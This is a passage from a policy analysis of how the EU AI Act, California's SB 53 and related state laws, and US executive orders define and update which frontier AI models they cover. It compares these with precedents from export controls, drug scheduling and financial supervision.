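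Although the Commission has not acted, it has gathered research on possible changes. Its Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and the European Commission (2025) published their six studies in October 2025. One study proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, another covers the use of safety benchmarks, and a third covers a model's reach. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The studies do not bind the Commission, but it can draw on them for most of the changes that Article 51(3) allows.

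In February 2026, LexisNexis summarised an internal Commission note that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He described the threshold as based on technology about two and a half years old and wrote that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

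In July 2026, the European Union's legislators amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They revised Article 97 to add delegated powers on other subjects but left the threshold at 10^25. They may have regarded changing the threshold as the Commission's job.

The Commission has been more active in enforcing the duties of companies that are already covered. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the Commission did not name the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part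 in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of them may have had until August 2027 to comply, because the Act gives extra time to models already on the market before August 2025, as Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes. Even so, it is worrying that so many companies had not engaged with the Commission, because the system depends on developers to notify it.

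### Guidelines in place of a new threshold

In practice, the Commission has made its most important decisions about scope in its July 2025 guidelines, which determine, among other things, which compute counts towards the threshold of 10^25 operations. Those choices can affect which models are covered more than the threshold's value does. If the Commission had decided to count a teacher model's training compute in distillation, every student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would start at 20 times the threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold would bring in fewer of the smallest student models than counting the teacher's compute would have.

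The guidelines also contain a kind of inheritance rule. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller, more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. This rule concerns the Act's lower category, not systemic risk, but it shows that the Commission can write such rules without a delegated act.

| Tool | What it can change | Delay once the Commission acts | Outside control |
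|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The status of one model | None in Article 52 | Developer may request reassessment after six months |
| Delegated act | Thresholds, benchmarks and the Annex XIII criteria | Usually three to six months | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of the Act | None | Courts can reject the reading |
| New law | Anything the treaties allow | Length of the legislative procedure | Parliament and the Council must both agree |

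The Commission can issue guidelines quickly, and it consulted the public before issuing these. But Parliament and the Council have no three-month period in which to block them. Although the guidelines do not bind developers, few companies will want to test the Commission's interpretation in court.

The guidelines cannot change the 10^25 threshold, and they do nothing about the growing number of ordinary models above it. They did settle questions that the Act had left open, such as how to treat reinforcement learning and distillation, just before the rules took effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. The EU has a workable one, but the Commission has so far been slow to decide to use it, and a shorter objection period would not have helped.

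Exemptions could also become a substitute for amending the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. If the Commission readily accepted arguments that such models are well behind the frontier, it would in effect raise the threshold one model at a time. That would be hard to square with Article 52, which allows exemptions only "exceptionally", and it would take dozens of decisions to do what one delegated act could do. The change would also be nearly invisible, since neither Parliament nor the public would see the reasons. Outsiders could at least notice which well-known large models are missing from the list that Article 52 already requires.

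## Updating the definition in the United States: state recommendations and federal designation

In California, a new threshold takes effect only if the legislature passes it, whereas in the EU it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council blocks it. California lawmakers have twice drafted bills allowing the definition to be updated by regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, and the legislature removed that power from the second before passing it.

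### How California lost the power to update

The first of these bills, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency missed the deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force, even if outdated, until the agency acted.

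The agency could have used this power to raise the effective threshold, but hardly to lower it. It could have reset the number of operations, but the statute would have kept its cost conditions of $100 million for a new model and $10 million for a fine-tuned one, both adjusted for inflation. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 to catch efficient models, a new model of that size would still have been outside the law, because it would have cost only about $7 million to train. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded even larger models. By their estimate, $100 million would have bought about 3.9 × 10^26 operations three years later.

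In his veto message, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom instead objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also called adaptability "critical". Both points support giving an agency more power over scope. In the California report that he then commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues similarly advised policymakers to create ways of updating the numbers and of replacing the metrics altogether, and pointed to the EU's designation criteria and scientific panel as an example.

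SB 53, the successor bill, initially took a similar approach. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes the version of 8 July 2025. Until the end of 2026, that version would have covered any developer that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general would have defined "large developer" by regulation and updated the definition every year. If the attorney general adopted no regulation, the 10^26 definition would have continued.

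The draft did not, however, let the attorney general add developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, without a new law. If he decided that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report promptly to the legislature with a proposal. For example, he could have replaced the compute threshold with a capability test, but could not have used that test to cover company B, the earlier example of an efficient laboratory with $40 million in revenue.

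The July draft also covered more of each company's models. It required a large developer to publish a report with every new foundation model, however little compute the model took to train, although the developer could explain why its safety protocol left some models out. By Sam McCandlish's account, most new Claude models in 2026 fell below the compute threshold. Under the July draft's original definition, Anthropic would still have had to publish a report on each of them if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

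Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed these provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the amendments among changes made "to address opposition concerns". They replaced the attorney general's power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The state interprets this limit to mean that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack.

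The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

A reasonable objection to the July version was that the attorney general would have decided which developers the law covered and also been the only official who could sue them. The obvious remedy was to have someone else write the definition, as SB 1047 would have done. The legislature turned to the department instead, but let it only suggest changes to the definition.

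### What the Department of Technology can recommend

The California Department of Technology, whose usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to change three definitions in SB 53. It must do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The statute's goal is for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover frontier developers with ample resources.

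Under these goals, the department largely has to target the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger, so its definition could stop covering models that are still dangerous, as other relative rules do. The July draft required the attorney general to warn the California Legislature about developers behind the frontier. The enacted law keeps the Legislature's finding that such developers may one day need additional legislation, but its section on updates does not require the department to report when that legislation is needed.

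The department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell that it is covered, ideally before it starts training
- how simple the test is
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The last three factors favour compute and revenue over capability tests. None of the five factors is about how well a definition separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The committee's analysis nevertheless says the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities, which would do poorly on three of the department's own five factors.

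The first factor is stronger than the others because it requires the department's recommendation to match any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26, the department would have to recommend 10^26 unless it found that the figure no longer served those purposes. The same would apply if Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic favours.

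The department collected public comments through an online form that closed on 1 June 2026, so nobody could use it to comment on later events. President Trump signed a new executive order on frontier models on 2 June, the Hugging Face hack followed in July, and Anthropic made its disclosure about compute in December. The department can still consider these events, since the statute requires it to assess recent evidence.

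The form also asked people to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and the department said it might publish the responses with respondents' names. The department was therefore unlikely to learn how much compute went into the leading models, the information it would benefit from most, because most companies treat that figure as a trade secret. Its first recommendations may also come too early to use the state's first yearly summary of safety incidents, which is due at about the same time.

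The section does not require legislators to vote on the department's recommendations. If they pass a new definition in 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028, according to Wiblin. That is 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. Over that period, the compute needed for a given ability will fall by a factor of about 5.7 if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 17 if it improves sixfold.

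Wiblin, who campaigns for stricter rules, describes two faster routes. An urgency bill takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so either route is possible if the party agrees. Changing a number in a definition might not seem urgent enough by itself, but legislators could include the change in a larger bill.

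### Who the November 2026 plan would cover

Such a bill may be coming. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state review released on 18 November 2026, came from the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the threshold. Four outside experts advised it. The review recommends wider incident reporting, binding safety standards, and constant oversight by independent evaluators. It also recommends letting the state shut models down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI.

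Accounts of the plan differ on which companies it would cover. The press release from the Governor of California describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". Wiblin describes minimum standards for every large frontier company, and CalMatters reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to show that they can shut their models down. The press release's wording would include a start-up with five employees, and few people would want such a company to pay for independent testing at every stage of training. The state presumably means something narrower, but neither the press release nor CalMatters' list of recommendations includes a new threshold. McCandlish says the review does criticize the current laws' reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

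The definition would matter much more under this plan than it does now. SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe their own precautions, so a company that the law covers by mistake loses some staff time. Under the plan, the same mistake could give outside evaluators full access to the company and expose its models to shutdown orders. Heim and Koessler argued that a crude proxy should trigger only duties that are easy to meet, so a bill that attached these powers to SB 53's existing definition would go against their advice.

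The cap on AI-driven research raises a different problem of scope, which is how to define AI research. According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share. The definition would have to prevent companies from avoiding the cap by calling the work something else. If an AI agent spends a day fixing software that a company uses both to train models and to serve customers, the law would also need a rule for how much of that day counts.

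Legislators can propose bills starting on 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has welcomed the plan and mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. According to Wiblin, he did not mention the cap on AI research.

In the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, also published in November, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the first choices California has to make, along with how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. They expect these choices to shape the state's approach for years. They also argue that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. If so, missing a frontier model is a more serious error than requiring an unnecessary report on a harmless one, because the missed model leaves a gap in the evidence, while the extra report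 is a fairly small burden. That would support a lower threshold for reporting than for stricter requirements.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would restore the power to update the definition by regulation. It lists several measures of a company's size, including its valuation, revenue, number of AI staff, and training compute above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". A commission could change the compute threshold without waiting for the legislature.

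### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, and their officials can likewise only recommend changes. A legislature can move quickly when it wants to, as New York's did. The governor signed the amended RAISE Act 14 weeks after the original, but she and lawmakers had already negotiated the amendment, and it brought New York's law into line with California's.

Copying a single definition made these laws easier to pass, but the next change will probably be harder. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 in 2027, the other two states would stay at 10^26 until they amended their own laws, and developers would have to follow two definitions instead of one. That would give companies a good argument against whichever state moved first.

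*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, argues that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good defence of the duties, since companies describe their own methods and can revise them each year. The argument does not extend to the definition, whose threshold of 10^26 operations is the kind of detailed rule that goes out of date.

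### A stopgap that outlived its order

The 10^26 figure first appeared in federal policy as a temporary measure. Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, it was to apply only until the Department of Commerce defined its own reporting conditions, which the department then had to keep updating. Developers could read the criterion and an official could change it without a vote in Congress, a combination that none of the three state laws has.

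But a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three states now have the order's temporary figure in their statutes, but without the power to update it.

### The classified benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies must also choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, determines which models qualify after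 consulting other officials. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set this up.

A model's training method makes no difference under this test. The NSA can designate a distilled model or a small laboratory's efficient model if it is good enough at hacking, and the agencies can change the threshold at any time. For hacking, the order therefore avoids most of the problems that affect compute thresholds. It does not cover biological weapons, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

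The order's text confirms what critics have said about its secrecy. It contains no published criteria and no way to appeal. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn that the NSA has designated its model. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the order does not require a public list of covered models or give developers a right to ask for a reassessment. Under its final section, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer who wanted to sue would have to rely on another law.

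The NSA director's role is less clear than most summaries suggest. Just after a passage about choosing the threshold, the order says that the director makes "such a determination." The phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order*, it gives the director the final decision on each model. Under any of these readings, the director has the main say over what the order covers.

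Designating a model triggers few requirements. Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing or pre-approval requirement. Where appropriate, agencies are also meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models to find weaknesses in their own systems, so designation marks a model as useful for defence as well as dangerous.

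Earlier drafts of the federal order were stronger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. One early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days for them. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony in late May after pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Industry pressure thus helped to weaken both SB 53 and the federal order. California gave up the power to redefine who has duties under SB 53, though those duties remained binding, while the White House kept the power to redefine the order's scope but made its duties voluntary.

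### Whether a designation needs an appeal

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that although most of the system is voluntary, developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. In the article, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complains that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to assign the label.

He is right about the label, but the NSA can't test a model without access to it. It can presumably get access to a public model as any customer would, but before release it needs the developer's cooperation or some power outside the order. If a developer declines to take part, the NSA may be able to designate the model only after the public has it, too late for the 30-day review to serve its purpose. The order is weakest for unreleased models, although it was written to give the government an early look at them.

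Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because models can learn published tasks in training, and a realistic test might include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a favourable response from its staff. One staff member called the classified benchmarks and the designation process important steps toward managing these risks more systematically.

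The government could publish the rule while keeping the tasks secret. It could say how many break-ins are needed to meet the threshold, in how many attempts and with how large a token budget, without revealing which network the model had to attack. Developers could then run similar tests and make a reasonable guess about how their models would do on the government's test.

Errors in secret tests also last longer. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the test was public, but only people with a security clearance could find similar errors in the NSA's benchmark. The harness matters as much as the test itself, so a developer who doesn't know which settings the NSA used can't tell whether the result reflects what the model can do.

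The order's label carries no duties, which makes an appeal less necessary, but other officials can attach consequences to the label later, and a label can do damage by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that the Department of Defense called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June. That designation was made under a different power and is little evidence of how the NSA would behave, but it shows how much a government label can harm a company. An analyst at the Cato Institute also warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

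The Congressional Research Service worries more about gaps in coverage. The voluntary system could fail if large developers refuse to take part, if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The public will have trouble judging whether the criteria are too narrow, because they are classified and the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress.

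### A suspension without a definition

The government has also acted against a single model without using any general definition. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service note mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The note does not identify the model or the legal authority for the demand.

Executive Order 14409 is probably not the legal basis for the suspension, because its framework for developers is voluntary and it gives no official the power to suspend access to a model. However, it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact, so the authority could have come from one of those laws. Without knowing which one, nobody can say which other models the government could suspend, or what a developer would have to show to restore access.

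A power like this is the fastest way to deal with a dangerous model, since officials don't have to wait for a threshold to be updated, but it gives other developers almost no guidance. It may also discourage the cooperation that the executive order depends on, because a company that gives the NSA early access to a model risks a demand to withdraw it if it scores high. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could look at how such demands affect companies' compliance.

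### Coverage by signature

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to stress that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Six companies signed the voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

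The accord covers the companies that signed it, so it needs no threshold. This definition can't go out of date the way a compute figure does, and a signatory can choose to apply the accord to its small models as well as its large ones. But a new laboratory isn't covered until it signs, and a reckless laboratory has little reason to sign.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could set one definition for the whole country, but by early December 2026 it had not passed any of the bills that would do so. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26, and Anthropic's draft probably uses 10^25. The Congressional Research Service lists two more proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain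 models before deployment.

Wiblin thinks strong federal rules would have to overcome a presidential veto, and that their supporters do not yet have the votes. He also thinks Congress is increasingly unlikely to override state laws. He advocates for California's plan, so he has some reason to be optimistic on the second point.

Congress has not yet passed a federal definition, and doing so could still make the updating problem worse. If Congress wrote a number into a statute and gave no agency the power to change it, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with that number wherever it could. If Congress also overrode the state laws, as Anthropic's draft would, no state could try a better definition. Congress could then correct a bad number only by passing another law, so Charlie Bullock's criticism that the draft gives the government almost no power to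 write rules matters more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

### One laboratory under both systems

The table compares who could change the scope under each of these measures.

| Measure | Who could change the scope | Main limit on the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Cost conditions stay in the statute | Vetoed in 2024 |
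| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney general, by yearly regulation | No smaller or less advanced developers without a new law | Replaced in September 2025 |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, after yearly advice | Ordinary legislative procedure | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Department of Commerce | Reporting duties only | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director and other agencies | Cyber capabilities only | Signed in June 2026 |

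Company B's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and is very good at hacking. California's SB 53 clearly does not cover it, and anyone could have told the Department of Technology so before June 2026. The department can recommend a threshold of 10^25 in its first report. If the legislature adopts that threshold on the normal timetable, B will become a frontier developer in January 2028, probably several models later. Even then, it would have only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million.

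Under the federal order, the NSA could designate B's model as soon as it had access and a test result, which might take a few weeks. B might not be told, and its customers and California's officials might never find out. B could also refuse to act on the designation. If the NSA had made a mistake, or had left out a more dangerous model from a company that the administration liked, outsiders would have no way to notice.

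California can't easily use the federal system to speed up its own. The Department of Technology has to consider federal thresholds, but it can't copy one that is classified. It could recommend that SB 53 cover any model the NSA designates, but then developers couldn't tell in advance whether the law applied to them, and nobody outside the government could verify whether it did. The department has to weigh five factors, including advance certainty for developers and outside verification. A public list of designated models would solve the verification problem, and the NSA could publish one without revealing any test questions.

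## What export controls, drug scheduling and financial supervision show

American officials have spent decades updating the rules on which computers need an export licence, which chemicals are illegal drugs and which financial companies need extra supervision. Computer export controls are the closest precedent for AI laws, because they also relied on counting operations.

### Computers above a speed limit

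In the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to sell a fast computer to China, India or Russia, because weapons designers might use it. Officials couldn't measure how much a machine would help a weapons programme, so the rules required a licence above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The president could change this limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, counts seven changes since 1993, which together raised the limit almost a thousandfold.

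| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers were catching up with the export limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the government expected a mass-market processor to reach 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn of 2000. As recently as mid-1999, the limit for a whole computer had been 7,000. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 was just above the 26,000 that the government expected eight-processor machines to reach early the next year.

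Buyers could also link many small computers, none of which needed a licence. Such clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. But they were harder to operate than a single large machine, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that the two were not equivalent. The licence rules still made it harder for some countries to get the computers they wanted.

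In 1997 Congress added two checks. First, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department of some sales that did not otherwise need a licence. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence. Second, the president had to justify each new limit in a report to Congress covering foreign availability, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. A higher notification threshold could take effect only after a waiting period, at first 180 days and later 60.

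The waiting period delayed increases in the notification threshold but not in the licence limit. The licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, while the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. Between those dates, a company could sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China without a licence, but three departments had a chance to object first.

The reports to Congress were a much weaker check. An earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 military uses for computers up to the new limit, but the August 2000 report covered only 22 of them. The report for the 2002 increase listed ten companies that were expected to sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS soon, but GAO found that only one was making them by May of that year. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on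 the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the evidence for the 1996 increase in the limit, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the evidence for the January 2001 increase. The increases took effect anyway. Requiring reasons for an increase did little because nobody had to accept those reasons before the limit changed.

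MTOPS was also a flawed measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out factors such as memory speed. In December 1997 a group of officials, companies and academics found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. But Congress had written the unit into law, and in 2002 the commerce secretary told the auditors that replacing it would require changing the statute.

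The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with *adjusted peak performance* in April 2006. The new measure counted only high-precision operations and gave more weight to processors designed for scientific work. The limit for countries such as China was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or about 2.5 trillion operations per second for a machine with ordinary processors. This limit also went out of date, and by 2018 officials had raised it to 29 weighted teraflops.

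### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales of AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more *and* had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, now called *total processing performance* (TPP), is

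TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and it exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The controls covered a chip only if it met both conditions, so reducing the data rate was enough to keep the A800 outside them.

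A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in a rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was high enough. The density test was meant to stop buyers combining many small chips to replace one large one, much as they had linked small computers in the 1990s. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also describes a "gray zone" of less powerful chips, for which sellers had to notify BIS first.

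Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the gray zone started for a chip of its density. The rule did not count memory speed, and the H20 had very fast memory, which helps a great deal in running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence, but it relented that summer.

Officials can also loosen the controls without changing the formula. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit. It still needed a licence, but sellers now had a realistic chance of getting one.

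### Renting computing power

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that exist only to recommend products or content are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million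 TPP, added up across the chips that these customers can use. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At the speed in the European Commission's H100 example, 750 chips would take about 315 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than eight years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore low if the aim is only to stop anyone training the largest models, but BIS also wants to restrict running them. The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, which addresses the clustering problem of the 1990s. A customer could apparently still spread its work over unconnected data centres, although it would struggle to train one large model that way.

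The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days afterwards to comment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

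BIS maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" based in China, and the National Law Review article takes BIS to mean that this had always included rented computing. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, covering cases such as a Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power. Even that claim would surprise a company that had relied on the earlier advice. As recently as May 2025, BIS described renting computing power to Chinese companies for AI training as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

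### Banned molecules and their variants

Drug law has a longer history of disputes over fair warning. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 places the drugs it controls on five lists, called *schedules*, and mostly identifies them by their chemistry. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. To add a drug by the normal procedure, the attorney general must get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, weigh eight factors, and offer a hearing. The Supreme Court later noted that this typically took 6 to 12 months.

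Chemists took advantage of the delay. The lists named fentanyl, a powerful opioid, so around 1980 underground laboratories began selling alpha-methylfentanyl, which differs from it by one small group of atoms and has similar effects. Alpha-methylfentanyl was not listed until 1981, and by then a chemist could move on to another variant.

In 1984 Congress let the attorney general place a drug in Schedule I temporarily when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general has to consider only three of the eight factors, all about abuse and the risk to public health, and must give 30 days' notice. At first, a temporary order could last a year, with a six-month extension while the full procedure was under way. In 2012 Congress lengthened the initial period to two years and the extension to one year.

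The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had been making "Euphoria", a stimulant that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had temporarily scheduled. They argued that Congress had given the attorney general too much power to create crimes. The Court held that the imminent-hazard standard and the required steps limited that power enough, even if criminal law required more guidance from Congress than other fields did. The statute barred direct court challenges to a temporary order, but a defendant could still contest the order's validity at trial.

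The Toubys also objected that one official could both define a crime and prosecute it. The Court replied that the Constitution separates powers between the branches of government, not within the executive branch. The same objection applies to the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which gave California's attorney general both roles. *Touby* suggests that such an arrangement can be constitutional under federal law, though the ruling doesn't show whether it is wise.

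### "Substantially similar" drugs

Officials must find each new drug before they can temporarily schedule it, but the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers unlisted drugs. It treats a substance meant for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require that its effects be substantially similar or stronger, or that the seller claim or intend them to be.

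The act does not define "substantially similar." Two molecules with similar structures can have very different effects, and chemists may disagree about whether the structures are similar at all. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over the drug AET because the definition was too vague as applied to it. The court found that scientists could not agree even on a method for judging structural similarity.

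Other courts have generally upheld the act, and in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court reduced the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under federal drug law, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects someone who sells a chemical without knowing its structure or effects, but it doesn't help a chemist who knows both and wants to find out in advance whether a jury will consider them similar enough to those of a controlled drug.

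In February 2018 the DEA tried a more precise method, a temporary order that placed in Schedule I every otherwise unlisted substance made by changing the fentanyl molecule in one or more of five specified ways. A chemist could tell from a substance's structure whether it was covered, without testing its effects, and the order included variants that nobody had made yet. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made the scheduling permanent through the HALT Fentanyl Act in July 2025.

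The definition is clear, but it covers molecules whose effects nobody has studied, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. The 2025 act therefore also simplified some registration rules for researchers. The class also excludes opioids with a different basic structure. Sellers have increasingly turned to one such group, the nitazenes, which the DEA has had to schedule separately.

### Designating financial companies

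In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG, which had huge losses on derivatives, because its failure could have brought down many other firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal banking agency, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a savings bank, but later acknowledged that it had underestimated the risk in the derivatives. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised companies that owned ordinary commercial banks, but similar risks had grown in companies that did not.

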